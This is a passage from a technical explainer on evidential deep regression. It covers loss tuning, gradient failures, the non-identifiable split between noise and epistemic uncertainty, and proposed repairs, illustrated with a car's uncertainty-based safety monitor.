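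Holding back an entire kind of familiar data would be a more informative check. The engineers could remove all lorries from the training set, train a network at each of several values of λ, and see which network best separates lorries from the vehicles it was trained on. They would then use that value of λ to train the final network on all the data, including the lorries. This requires several extra training runs but adds nothing to the running time in the car. It assumes that a value that works for lorries will also work for cranes. Repeating the test with buses and motorcycles would show whether the best λ at least stays the same when a different vehicle is left out.

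Amini and colleagues list the tuning of λ among the method's main limitations. They suggest exploring dual optimisation, in which designers typically set a limit on a penalty and the training procedure adjusts the penalty's weight to meet it. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and familiar data would be no more useful for choosing it than for choosing λ.

### No guarantee away from the training data

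As with the mean-and-variance network, the loss does not constrain the outputs for a crane, so it does not require ν to be low there. If the epistemic variance does rise for the crane, the rise comes from how the network extrapolates from its training images.

Many networks use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged. Far enough from the data in any one direction, every raw output of such a network changes linearly with distance. If the raw output for ν slopes downwards, ν approaches zero and the epistemic variance rises with distance, as long as the noise estimate does not fall faster. If it slopes upwards, ν keeps growing and the network appears more certain as the input moves further from the data. The training data influence the slope near the edge of the region they cover, but no term in the loss makes it negative.

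In 2020, one of the four reviewers of Amini and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected that the network sees only familiar data and has no structural property that would ensure high uncertainty elsewhere. The reviewer thought that such a property exists in ensembles and in Gaussian processes, models whose uncertainty typically returns to a preset level far from the data. The reviewer asked for an experiment showing that uncertainty does not fall again as the distance from the training data increases. The cubic plots show uncertainty rising just beyond the edge of the training data, which does not settle this.

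The reviewer also questioned what the penalty measures, arguing that it lowers the evidence where training targets conflict, which can be a sign of noise. Where examples are few but don't conflict, the errors can be small, and the penalty then has little effect.

In their reply, Amini and colleagues agreed that the method "provides no guarantees" of high epistemic uncertainty far from familiar data. They argued that their extensive experiments, and results from similar classification methods trained only on familiar data, supported the claim that uncertainty increases on unfamiliar inputs. They added that training on unfamiliar examples, when available, would undoubtedly improve the method.

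The reviewer raised the paper's score but still hesitated to recommend acceptance, calling the method's success a "serendipitous coincidence" without a theoretical explanation. This particularly concerned the reviewer because uncertainty estimates are meant to improve safety. Another reviewer thought the experiments were strong enough to justify publication despite the open theoretical questions, and the conference accepted the paper.

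Both positions are reasonable for a research paper, but a safety monitor needs more than the authors' reply offers. Experiments can show that the uncertainty rose for the unfamiliar inputs they included, but without a mechanism that forces it to rise, the result might not hold for a different network or kind of input. The reviewer also asked whether the uncertainty estimates would still hold after much longer training, which matters to the car's engineers because they might retrain their network or extend its training many times.

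### When the loss explains errors as uncertainty

The loss can also cause problems on the training data itself. The gradient of the likelihood term with respect to the prediction γ is

(2α + 1) · ν(γ − y) / (ν(y − γ)² + 2β(1 + ν))

This gradient has ν in its numerator, so it vanishes as ν approaches zero, however wrong the prediction is. With α = 3, β = 2 and an error of 2 metres, its size is 1.56 at ν = 4 but only 0.07 at ν = 0.02, the value the crane would need in the earlier example. An ordinary squared-error loss gives a gradient of 4 in both cases. Oh and Shin explain that the network can lower its loss by increasing its uncertainty instead of correcting its prediction. Once it has done so, that training example has little further influence on the prediction. The evidence penalty also pulls γ towards the target, but this pull weakens as the evidence falls.

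Nix and Weigend saw a similar effect in their mean-and-variance network, which learned little in regions where it had predicted high noise early in training. Here the network learns little from examples with low ν, which often come from sparse parts of the data and are the ones it most needs to learn from.

Oh and Shin demonstrated this on a wavy artificial curve with 900 training points between x = −3 and x = 6 and only 20 between x = 6 and x = 10. The standard evidential network did not fit the points in the sparse region, while the other models they tried, including an ensemble, fitted them acceptably. Oh and Shin nevertheless describe the evidential network's uncertainty as well calibrated. A monitor could correctly flag the sparse region, but it would be flagging errors that better training could have avoided.

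An obvious fix is to add a squared-error term, which acts only on γ and has a gradient that does not depend on ν. However, all four outputs share most of their weights, so a change that improves γ can disturb the other three. Oh and Shin prove that the squared error and the likelihood term always push γ in the same direction, so any conflict must come from the likelihood term's effect on ν, α and β. They conjecture that the conflict is worst when the likelihood term is reducing the evidence, which happens when the squared error exceeds the limits given earlier.

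The multi-task loss therefore uses the ordinary squared error up to the lower of the two limits and a straight line beyond it. For the example network, the gradient of the added term stops growing at 1.83, whereas the gradient of the ordinary squared error would be 4 for an error of 2 metres and 20 for 10 metres. In practice, the method applies the smallest limit in each training batch to the whole batch.

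Oh and Shin tested both versions on three datasets of drug–protein binding strengths. Calibration error here is the gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals, averaged over 100 confidence levels. Lower is better for both measures.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard evidential loss | With squared error | With limited squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Mean squared error | 0.275 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
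| Davis | Calibration error | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.156 |
| Kiba | Mean squared error | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.181 |
| Kiba | Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| BindingDB | Mean squared error | 0.704 | 0.637 | 0.694 |
| BindingDB | Calibration error | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.015 |

The ordinary squared error gave the most accurate of these three models on every dataset but worsened calibration on two. The limited version gave the best calibration on all three datasets, with smaller gains in accuracy. An engineer who cares mainly about the distance estimate might prefer the ordinary squared error, but the limited version is more useful for a monitor that relies on the error bars.

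On nine standard regression datasets, the limited version had a lower average prediction error than the standard loss on six, a higher one on two and the same on one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Oh and Shin took the standard method's results from the original paper instead of rerunning it, and several of the differences are smaller than the reported standard errors.

### When α gets stuck

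A different failure affects α, which the network computes by applying softplus to a raw output z and adding 1. Softplus is nearly flat when z is very negative. At z = −5, its slope is about 0.007, so gradients passing through it shrink roughly 150-fold. At the same point, α is about 1.007, so with β = 2 the aleatoric variance β/(α − 1) is about 300 square metres. Training may be unable to reduce this variance because z hardly changes.

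*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the range where α is close to 1 the high uncertainty area. It proves that the gradients of both the likelihood term and the evidence penalty with respect to z vanish there. The same happens if the network uses ReLU or an exponential function instead of softplus.

The claim that the network cannot learn from examples where α approaches 1 overstates the result. The proof covers only the gradient for α, and the prediction, γ, can still improve. With ν = 4, β = 2 and an error of 2 metres, the gradient for γ still has a magnitude of 0.67 as α approaches 1. It is more certain that the estimated uncertainty stays far too high.

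To free α, Ye and colleagues add the term

−λ₁ · |y − γ| · log(exp(α − 1) − 1)

The logarithm reverses softplus and recovers z, so the added term's gradient with respect to z is always −λ₁|y − γ|. The term therefore always pushes α up, most strongly where the error is largest. This opposes the evidence penalty, which pushes α down in proportion to the same error. If λ₁ is at least as large as λ, the new term outweighs the penalty's effect on α everywhere, including far from the region it was meant to fix. When α exceeds about 1.69, the logarithm is also positive, so the added term falls as the error grows and pushes γ away from y unless the software blocks its effect on γ.

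Ye and colleagues tested the repair on the cubic curve and the same indoor depth dataset that Amini and colleagues used. In one set of runs, they started the network in the high-uncertainty area by giving it a large negative offset. The standard network stayed there and had a calibration error of 0.226 on the depth images, compared with 0.024 for the repaired version. These runs show that a network has trouble leaving the area, but not how often ordinary training leads into it.

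From an ordinary starting point, the calibration error was 0.137 for the standard loss and 0.029 with the repair. However, Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033 for the standard loss on this dataset, also with λ = 0.1, so much of the apparent improvement may come from a poor run of the standard method. The two results for the standard loss also show that the calibration of evidential regression can vary considerably between implementations.

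Ye and colleagues found the same problem in Meinert and Lavin's multivariate method, which uses a different function to limit the number of imagined observations. They adapted their term to that method, and it helped there too. Their experiments and those of Oh and Shin were all on regression tasks.

### Evidence from classification

In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), Pandey, Choi and Yu studied the corresponding failure in classification. When an evidential classifier outputs zero evidence for every class, the gradient of its loss vanishes and the example no longer affects training. They demonstrated this with four images of handwritten digits. A standard classifier learned all four, while an evidential classifier with ReLU outputs learned only two, and its evidence for the other two fell to about zero.

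A strong penalty on incorrect evidence makes this failure more common. Pandey and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied the weight of a Kullback-Leibler penalty. Without the penalty, the classifier was highly confident in almost all its predictions, including wrong ones. With a weight of 1.0, its accuracy fell to 34.3%, and many of its outputs gave the classes nearly equal probabilities.

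The calibration error of that failed classifier was only 1.6%, because its low confidence matched its low accuracy. An engineer who tuned the penalty by calibration alone might have chosen this setting.

Their repair adds a term that raises the evidence for the correct class. The term is strongest when there is no evidence, weakens as evidence accumulates, and switches off once the raw output for the correct class is positive. With the penalty weight still at 1.0, adding the term kept accuracy at about 70%, but the calibration error was 26.4% because the classifier was underconfident.

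In the main comparison, the repair made much less difference. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.6% to 76.1% with softplus outputs and from 75.8% to 76.0% with exponential outputs. Evidential classifiers with ReLU outputs reached only 55.5%, so the choice of output function mattered far more than the added term.

Pandey and colleagues tested their method only on classification. Even their experiment on restoring damaged photographs of faces used the network to choose among 1,024 stored image codes. Their fix raises the evidence for the correct class, so it has no direct equivalent in evidential regression, which has no classes. The closest counterpart is the term that Ye and colleagues add to raise α, but that term grows with the prediction error, while the classification term depends on how little evidence there is.

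## Whether training can tell noise from lack of knowledge

The repairs by Oh and Shin and by Ye and colleagues help a network find outputs with a lower loss. Meinert and colleagues argue that even the outputs with the lowest loss would not divide the uncertainty correctly between noise and missing knowledge, a problem these repairs don't address. Their argument is mathematical, so it applies to any network trained with the standard loss, regardless of the amount of data.

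### Four parameters, three quantities

The argument has four steps:

1. The likelihood term depends on the network's outputs only through the Student-t predictive distribution.
2. Three quantities fix a Student-t distribution: its centre γ, its squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να), and its 2α degrees of freedom.
3. The NIG distribution has four parameters, so β and ν can change together without changing any of these three quantities. The likelihood term stays the same as long as β(1 + ν)/ν does.
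4. The evidence penalty contains ν but not β. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing ν and adjusting β to compensate, whatever the data are.

A quantity is identifiable from a training objective if different values of it give different losses. The likelihood term identifies γ, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, but not β and ν separately.

The two variances depend on exactly the part that is missing. Let V be the total variance, β(1 + ν)/(ν(α − 1)), which the likelihood term does identify. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so the two parts are

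aleatoric variance = V · ν/(1 + ν)

epistemic variance = V · 1/(1 + ν)

For a given V, ν alone sets the aleatoric and epistemic shares. The table shows three networks that are given the same image and all output γ = 10 metres and α = 3. The first has the same ν and β as the earlier example. The last two columns give the loss terms for an error of 2 metres with λ = 0.01.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Likelihood term | Evidence penalty |
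|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.93 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2.93 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.93 | 0.07 |

All three networks make the same forecast, with the same total variance of 1.25 square metres and the same tails, so no observed distance could be evidence for one over another. But a monitor that raises an alarm when epistemic variance exceeds 0.5 square metres would accept the first network and reject the other two.

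Meinert and Lavin, who first described the problem, compare it to adding two independent Gaussian variables with the same mean. The sum is Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Someone who sees only the sums can estimate the total variance but can't recover the two separate variances, even from a million examples.

Other statistical models separate noise from variation in the mean by using groups of observations. If the car's engineers had many scenes with ten distance readings each, they could estimate σ² from the scatter within scenes and the variation in μ from the scatter between scene averages. The evidential loss makes no such comparison. As Meinert and Lavin note, it technically fits a separate distribution to each data point, and only the network's shared weights connect neighbouring points.

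### Where the penalty leads

The penalty, however, is smallest for the third network, because the total evidence 2ν + α falls from 11 to 5 to 3.5 down the table. This total approaches 3 as ν approaches zero, so the loss is lowest in the limit where ν is zero and all of V counts as epistemic.

In the fog example, nearly all of the total variance of 36.4 square metres counted as noise because ν was 90. If training lowered ν to 0.02 and kept the forecast the same, the aleatoric variance would fall to 0.7 and the epistemic variance would rise to 35.7. The fog would then look like an unfamiliar scene, although the training set contains many examples of fog.

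Meinert and Lavin say that the penalty breaks the tie between equally likely settings, while Meinert and colleagues say that it doesn't resolve the problem. Both are correct. The penalty makes different values of ν give different losses, but the value with the lowest loss is the same for a foggy road, a clear road and a road that appears only once in the training set.

Tuning λ can't move this minimum. Any positive λ makes the loss fall as ν approaches zero, and a larger λ only makes the slope steeper. With λ = 0, the loss is the same for every ν, so the learned ν depends on the starting weights and the path training takes.

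The network's structure does little to prevent such an extreme solution, even though all four outputs share most of their weights. When a raw output z is very negative, softplus(z) is close to eᶻ, so lowering the raw outputs for ν and β by the same amount shrinks both ν and β by about the same factor. For small ν, that leaves β(1 + ν)/ν almost unchanged. The network can do this for every image by lowering two constants in its last layer.

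### Learning speed as the hidden signal

Fully minimising the loss would make the epistemic estimate useless, yet the published plots look sensible. Meinert and colleagues reproduced these plots when they repeated the cubic experiment. Between x = −7 and x = 7, their networks gave large epistemic uncertainty where they had no training data, though the curves varied between networks.

To find out why, they recorded the outputs over 500 passes through the training data and averaged them across the 50 networks. The penalty's gradient with respect to ν is proportional to the size of the prediction error, so ν fell quickly where the early predictions were far off. As the predictions improved, the gradient shrank. The errors in the first few passes therefore mostly determined how small ν eventually became.

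On the cubic curve, this makes plausible-looking uncertainty estimates more likely. A new network typically predicts values near zero everywhere. At x = 4, where the curve reaches 64, its first errors are around 64, while at x = 0 they are almost entirely noise. Training therefore lowers ν more near the ends of the range than in the middle. If ν keeps falling past the ends, the epistemic variance rises where the data stop.

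The likelihood term also slows the fall of ν. The square root of the squared scale, √(β(1 + ν)/(αν)), is the width of the Student-t distribution. Meinert and colleagues describe roughly three stages:

- While errors are large, both loss terms push ν down.
- Once the prediction has improved, the distribution is too wide. The likelihood term now favours a larger ν or a smaller β, and this opposes the penalty.
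- When the width reaches about 3, the true noise level, the likelihood term no longer holds ν in place. Training can lower ν along the line of equal likelihood, but slowly, since the remaining errors are small.

They also tried a penalty on ν in a model whose likelihood did not contain ν. Common training algorithms then drove ν to zero within numerical precision, even with a very small λ. The coupling between ν, α and β in the standard loss therefore delays the collapse long enough for the differences between regions to remain.

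This account also bears on the NeurIPS reviewer's question about much longer training. In the last stage, the forecast is already good and only the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance still changes. So two engineers who stop training at different times could have equally accurate networks with different epistemic variances.

Slow learning can be a sign of missing knowledge, because a rare type of scene contributes few examples to each pass through the data and the network tends to learn it late. Meinert and colleagues suggest that the training history might even offer a way around the identifiability problem, since it contains information that the final loss does not. However, a network can also learn slowly because the target changes steeply or because the data are noisy, and more examples would not remove the noise. Learning speed cannot be measured for the crane, which never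 appeared in training.

For these reasons, Meinert and colleagues call the method a heuristic. They conclude that its epistemic values have no standard Bayesian or frequentist meaning, and that only relative changes are informative. Jürgens and colleagues reach a similar view of evidential methods for classification and counts as well as regression.

In the cubic experiment, the wrong split made the aleatoric estimate far too low. The estimated standard deviation, √(β/(α − 1)), should have been constant at 3, but it peaked at about 0.7. With α near 2 and a Student-t width near 3, this peak implies a ν of about 0.03. Even at the peak, the formulas therefore classify about 97% of the total variance as epistemic, in a range covered by 1,000 training points.

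Amini and colleagues had reported that their method captured the noise accurately within the training range of the same curve. They used the same λ, but their learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, was ten times higher. If training settings explain the difference in results, that supports the argument, because a well-defined estimate should not depend so strongly on how training proceeds.

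### Noise that lowers the evidence

The penalty has a second fault, which would remain even if ν had a sensible minimum. It uses the raw error |y − γ|, which includes noise. Even when the network predicts the true mean exactly, Gaussian noise makes the average absolute error about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or about 2.4 on the cubic curve, where the standard deviation is 3. The penalty keeps pushing the evidence down at that rate, no matter how many examples the network has seen.

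In the car example, noise with a standard deviation of 6 metres in fog gives an average absolute error of about 4.8 metres, compared with 0.8 metres on a clear road, where the standard deviation is 1 metre. The penalty therefore pushes the evidence down six times as strongly in fog, even if the training set contains as many foggy images as clear ones. A monitor that uses ν would tend to flag noisy scenes as unfamiliar.

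Amini and colleagues responded to a similar objection from the NeurIPS reviewer with an experiment the reviewer had suggested. They based the data on the cubic curve, with noise that increased towards the middle of the training range. The plots show high aleatoric uncertainty in the noisy middle and a separate epistemic estimate. They took this as evidence that the method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

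For this experiment, however, they replaced the absolute error in the penalty with the standard score, which is the error divided by a standard deviation. If the network estimates the noise level correctly, the average size of this score is about 0.8 both in fog and on a clear road, so the penalty is no longer harsher for noisy scenes. The experiment supports this modified penalty but doesn't answer the reviewer's objection to the penalty in the published loss, which the other experiments used.

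The choice of standard deviation also matters. If the error is divided by the method's own aleatoric estimate, √(β/(α − 1)), the penalty no longer favours a ν of zero, because along the line of equal likelihood this estimate shrinks as ν falls and the standard score grows. For α = 3, the penalty is lowest at ν ≈ 0.65. This does not solve the problem, because 0.65 comes from the algebra of the penalty and would be the same for an image with thousands of similar training examples as for one with none.

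Meinert and colleagues divide by the Student-t width instead:

L = L_NLL + λ · (|y − γ| / width)ᵖ · (2ν + α)

where the exponent p is 1 or 2. The likelihood term identifies the width, so this version adjusts for noise without relying on the ambiguous split. The width stays constant along the line of equal likelihood, though, and the penalty still falls as ν approaches zero. It repairs the leakage of noise and leaves the first fault in place.

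The new penalty made no significant difference on the cubic curve, where the noise is the same everywhere. Meinert and colleagues therefore designed a harder test, the binary pulse. The target is 0 except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.005 around x = 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of 0.5 and 0.1 to the right. A small network trained on 1,000 points can't fit such a narrow spike, so its epistemic uncertainty should be high there and should fall off equally on both sides.

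With the original penalty, the epistemic estimate was lopsided because it partly reflected the larger noise on one side. The modified method gave a roughly symmetric epistemic estimate and a better noise estimate, though results still varied between individual networks.

This comparison changed two things at once. Besides normalising the error, the modified method replaced the Student-t likelihood with a Gaussian of variance β/ν, dropping α:

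L = log σ² + (1 + λν) · (y − γ)²/σ², with σ² = β/ν

The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. On the cubic curve, the Gaussian version produced similar plots, but its estimates varied significantly more from one network to the next. Meinert and colleagues think that the extra parameter α stabilises training, and that for most applications this is worth a small bias in the noise estimate.

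### Redefining the two measures

Since the likelihood term identifies the Student-t width, Meinert and colleagues propose to use it as the measure of noise. As the measure of missing knowledge they propose 1/√ν, which is the ratio of the original epistemic standard deviation to the original aleatoric one. For the three networks from the earlier table, the measures compare as follows:

| ν | β | Original aleatoric standard deviation (m) | Student-t width (m) | 1/√ν |
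|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 2 |

The new noise measure is the same for all three networks, as it should be when they make the same forecast. On the cubic curve it came close to the true value of 3, whereas the original measure had peaked at 0.7. A small offset remained because the data are Gaussian and a Student-t distribution with α near 2 has heavier tails.

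The width still includes more than noise. In the binary pulse experiment, it rose at the spike, where the network fitted poorly. Nix and Weigend's variance output similarly included error from their laser model's poor fit. On depth images, the width behaved almost exactly like the original epistemic estimate, which makes the evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs harder to interpret.

After the redefinition, the measure 1/√ν is still as ambiguous as before, with values from 0.5 to 2 for identical forecasts. But it no longer affects the noise estimate, and because it has no unit, people are unlikely to mistake it for an error in metres. An engineer could use it to rank images but would have to find a threshold by experiment.

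Meinert and colleagues write that they "cannot fundamentally fix the underlying issue". They suspect that no method of this kind can separate the two uncertainties exactly by minimising a loss. They also question whether every application needs an exact figure. If the system uses the figure only to decide when to reject a prediction and call a person, its exact size matters less than whether it rises at the right times. A method that needs no unfamiliar data for training can be highly valuable for that purpose if users validate it carefully.

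Later papers have accepted the criticism to varying degrees. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the original formulas but warns that the split between the two uncertainties is not identifiable and is sensitive to the form of the loss. *EviNAM* (2026), which also shows how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, refers to another way to calculate the two uncertainties as a response to the surplus parameter.

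### Removing or measuring the fourth parameter

The two direct ways to deal with a surplus parameter are to remove it or to measure it. Meinert and Lavin removed it by tying together the two counts of imagined observations. For a single target, the tie is 2α = rν, where the designers choose the constant r. The network then has three free outputs for three identifiable quantities, and the loss no longer needs an evidence penalty.

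The split between aleatoric and epistemic variance then depends on r. With α = 3 and a total variance of 1.25 square metres, r = 1 gives ν = 6 and an epistemic variance of 0.18, while r = 6 gives ν = 1 and an epistemic variance of 0.625. ν now also depends on α, which the likelihood term fits to the heaviness of the tails. Meinert and Lavin warn that this heaviness is hard to estimate because few observations fall in the tails. They fitted Student-t distributions to simulated data, 200 times at each sample size, and small samples gave biased estimates.

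*ELECTRIC* (2026), on the reconstruction of medical scans, proposes a different construction, in which the network outputs a number of observations, their average and their scatter, and the Bayesian update rule turns these into NIG parameters. Since that rule raises ν and α together, it links them much as a fixed ratio does, and the network still has to learn the number of observations from the loss.

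*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2025) compared the tie with the evidence penalty in networks that predict amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. On noise-free data, both versions had an average relative error of about 0.003% and gave well-calibrated estimates of aleatoric uncertainty.

When Bahl and colleagues added noise only to collisions within a narrow energy range, the penalty version gave "significantly worse results", and they continued with the tied version alone. The tied version recovered the noisy region well when the noise was 1% or 10% of the amplitude, but blurred the region's edges at 0.1%. The penalty version's worse performance is consistent with the explanation that noise leaks into the evidence, but they did not test this.

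Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, takes the second route and measures the noise separately. Given γ, α, V and an independent value u for the aleatoric variance, the missing parameters follow from simple algebra:

β = (α − 1)u and ν = u/(V − u)

For the three networks in the earlier example, V is 1.25. If a separate measurement gives u = 1, then β = 2 and ν = 4, so only the first network is right. If it gives u = 0.625, only the second network is right. There is no solution for a measured u above 1.25, so in that case either the network or the measurement is wrong.

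Wang tested this on simulated computed tomography (CT) scans. He first trained a network to reconstruct images from X-ray measurements, using the likelihood term alone, and froze it. He then simulated each scan repeatedly with fresh noise, measured the variance of the network's output at each pixel, and trained an additional output to predict that variance from a single scan. On 30 new simulated objects at five X-ray doses, the predicted pixel variances had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 with the variances measured over 400 repeated simulations. At least 98.8% of the pixels at each dose had a valid solution for ν.

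The experiment used small synthetic images and a single training run. It had no true epistemic variance to compare with, so it shows that one can measure the noise part but does not test the remainder. The remainder may also include more than missing knowledge. A network that ignored its input would give the same output for every repeated scan, so its measured noise variance would be zero. The method would then classify all its uncertainty as epistemic, including uncertainty that no amount of training data could remove.

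The car's engineers could measure the laser scanner's noise by scanning one scene many times. This would miss part of the aleatoric variance of a foggy image, which also comes from scenes that look the same but contain obstacles at different distances. To measure the rest, they would need many such scenes, which are hard to find or simulate.

### Counting evidence in next-token prediction

Regression data contain no true value of ν to check estimates against. Text offers a rough substitute, because short strings of characters recur and can be counted. *Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026) uses these counts to test whether giving evidence its own output makes it measure support from the training data.

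The models in the study read eight characters of *Moby-Dick* and predict the next one. They output a Dirichlet distribution over 48 possible characters, with separate outputs for the average probabilities and the sum S, which represents the evidence. S can therefore change without changing the prediction. The number of times an eight-character string occurs in the training text serves as the correct amount of support for that string.

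Wang trained some models only to predict text and gave others the counts as an additional target for S. He withheld the counts of 20% of the strings to test whether what the models learned would generalize. A simple correlation between S and the counts could be misleading, because models are often more confident about common strings. He therefore measured the rank correlation between the two after controlling for the confidence of the prediction.

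| Training | Remaining correlation on withheld strings | AUROC for strings absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction loss, no counts | 0.001 | 0.507 |
| Usual evidential classification loss, no counts | 0.001 | 0.508 |
| Ordinary prediction loss with counts | 0.201 | 0.772 |
| Usual evidential classification loss with counts | 0.022 | 0.562 |

Without counts, S carried essentially no information about support beyond the model's confidence. With counts and the ordinary prediction loss, the correlation was still modest, but a test on matched pairs gave a clearer result. The two strings in each pair had the same predicted character and similar confidence, but one appeared at most twice in training and the other at least 20 times. S was higher for the more common string in 82% of the withheld pairs.

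The evidential loss conflicted with the count target. Giving the counts more weight raised the correlation to 0.133 in a single run, but prediction accuracy fell to 33.6%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary loss with counts.

Even the successful model had limits that matter for a monitor. Its estimates of the counts had a larger average error, on a logarithmic scale, than a constant guess, because most strings occur only a few times. Its evidence also did not help identify wrong predictions. When Wang accepted predictions in order of their evidence, the error rate averaged 51.5% across all cut-offs. The model was wrong 51.7% of the time overall, so a random order would have done about as well. Ordering by the spread of the predicted probabilities lowered the average to 28.3%. More than half of the errors occurred on strings the model had seen in training, often because several next characters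 were possible.

The central result carries over to regression because the algebra is the same. In the model with the ordinary prediction loss and no counts, S has no effect on the loss, just as ν has no effect on the likelihood term when β compensates. The usual evidential classification loss depends on S, and the evidence penalty depends on ν, but neither includes a target for how much support an input has. A separate output makes it possible to represent that support, but the network also needs a training signal for it.

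The study's effect sizes do not generalize. It covers one novel, small models and Dirichlet outputs, and it did not test a penalty that scales with the prediction error. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the learning-speed signal in evidential regression follows the amount of data. Testing that would require training regression networks on data sets of different sizes. The remedy is also harder to apply to camera images. The same eight characters can appear hundreds of times in a book, but a camera almost never records the same image twice, so the car's engineers would first have to decide which images count as similar.

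## Whether the epistemic estimate shrinks as data grow

More data could remove epistemic uncertainty, so an estimate of it should fall toward zero as the number of relevant examples grows without limit. The estimate from the Bayesian update for the parked car does this because each reading adds 1 to ν. Nothing in an evidential network adds 1 to ν for each example, so whether its estimate shrinks depends on the loss.

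*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets two conditions for epistemic uncertainty. It must fall on average as the training set grows, and in the limit of infinite training data, the second-order distribution must shrink to a single point, leaving no uncertainty about the parameters of the likelihood.

Both conditions apply only to kinds of input that keep appearing in the training data. Ten million more road images without a crane should leave the uncertainty about cranes high. The conditions also apply only if the network can represent the true distribution.

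### Relative and absolute measures

A relative measure of epistemic uncertainty only ranks inputs, for example by rating the crane as more uncertain than the fog. An absolute measure also has a scale, so it could support the statement that the true mean distance for scenes like the foggy one is probably within 0.5 metres of the estimate. With noise of 6 metres, that takes about 144 comparable images, since 6/√144 = 0.5. With 10,000 images, the range would narrow to 0.06 metres.

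What a monitor's builders want to claim determines which measure they need:

| Claim | Measure needed |
|---|---|
| This image scores higher than 99% of familiar images | Relative |
| These 500 images are the most useful ones to label next | Relative |
| The mean distance for this image lies within 0.5 m of the estimate | Absolute |
| Twice as many foggy images have halved the epistemic variance | Absolute |
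| An alarm threshold of 0.25 m² keeps its meaning after retraining | Absolute |

The last two claims compare two networks trained on different data. A score can rank images well within each network even if its scale differs between networks, so good rankings are no evidence that the estimate shrinks.

### Inner and outer losses

A second-order distribution gives weight to many candidate likelihoods, and a loss can combine them in two ways. An inner loss averages the candidates and then takes the negative logarithm of the averaged density at the target. An outer loss takes the negative logarithm for each candidate and then averages the results. Jürgens and colleagues classify Amini and colleagues' method as inner, since averaging the Gaussians produces the Student-t distribution used in its loss. Most classification methods, including Sensoy and colleagues', use outer losses.

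The difference affects the width of the distribution. For a yes-or-no question, the two Dirichlet distributions from earlier, with parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50), both have an average of 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the inner loss is therefore −log 0.5 = 0.693 for both. The outer loss, which takes the logarithm inside the average, is 1.00 for the flat distribution and 0.698 for the narrow one. It would be 0.693 for a distribution concentrated entirely on 0.5. The inner loss doesn't depend on the width, while the outer loss is lower for a narrower distribution with the same average, regardless of the number of training examples.

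For the NIG distribution, the outer loss is

½ [ (α/β)(y − γ)² + 1/ν + log β − ψ(α) + log 2π ]

where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. The only term that contains ν is 1/ν, which falls as ν rises. Without a penalty, training with an outer loss therefore pushes ν up without limit and the epistemic variance towards zero, even for a scene that appears once in the training set.

### Collapse without a penalty

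Bengs and colleagues (2022) proved this collapse for classification. They analysed outer losses with Dirichlet distributions, with and without a bonus for spread weighted by λ. Without the bonus, a distribution concentrated on one point minimises the loss whatever the size of the training set, which violates the first condition.

The proof assumes a convex loss and a network flexible enough to output any second-order distribution for each input. For a convex loss, the average of the losses is never lower than the loss of the average, so replacing a spread-out distribution with a single point at its average can't raise the loss. Jürgens and colleagues extend the result from Dirichlet distributions to the other common cases, including outer losses for regression. Neither proof covers evidential regression in its standard form, because its loss is inner.

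Bengs and colleagues also claimed that, for outer losses with the entropy bonus, the distribution fails to shrink to a point even with unlimited data if λ is too large, and the uncertainty fails to fall with sample size if λ is too small. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found the same error in the proofs of both claims, which treat the entropy of a single point as zero. A distribution spread evenly over a width w has entropy log w, which goes to minus infinity as w shrinks to zero. Any bonus for entropy therefore makes the loss infinite when the distribution is a single point. According to Shen and colleagues, the claim about small λ no longer holds after the correction, but the claim about large λ extends to every positive λ.

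### No proper second-order score

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that virtually no loss would solve this problem. They require a loss to be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the prediction is the true distribution. The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. If it rains on 70% of days like this one, a forecast of 70% gives the lowest average loss.

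The second-order version assumes that class probabilities are drawn from a true second-order distribution, and that one label is then drawn using those probabilities. A proper second-order loss would be lowest on average when the network outputs that true distribution.

Single labels carry information only about the average probability of "yes". Suppose that probability follows a beta distribution with parameters (1, 1) in one world and (50, 50) in another. Half the labels are "yes" in both worlds, so any loss that compares the network's output with a label has the same expected value in both. The same output therefore minimises the loss in both worlds, but it can match the true distribution in at most one. The argument applies to both inner and outer losses, and the paper treats both classification and regression.

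Shen and colleagues consider this result less restrictive than it looks, because training can instead minimise the divergence from a target distribution. This works if a meaningful target is available, for example from an ensemble. But the usual evidential losses construct their target from a single label, so they are still losses on labels and the argument applies to them.

### Comparing with repeated training sets

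Jürgens and colleagues propose testing an epistemic estimate against how much predictions would vary if the training data were collected again. The car's engineers would gather 100 separate training sets of the same size, train an ordinary mean-and-variance network on each, and give all 100 networks the foggy image. The distribution of the 100 predictions approximates what they call the reference distribution. The networks would usually agree more closely if each were trained on more images. A deep ensemble is similar, but its members share one training set.

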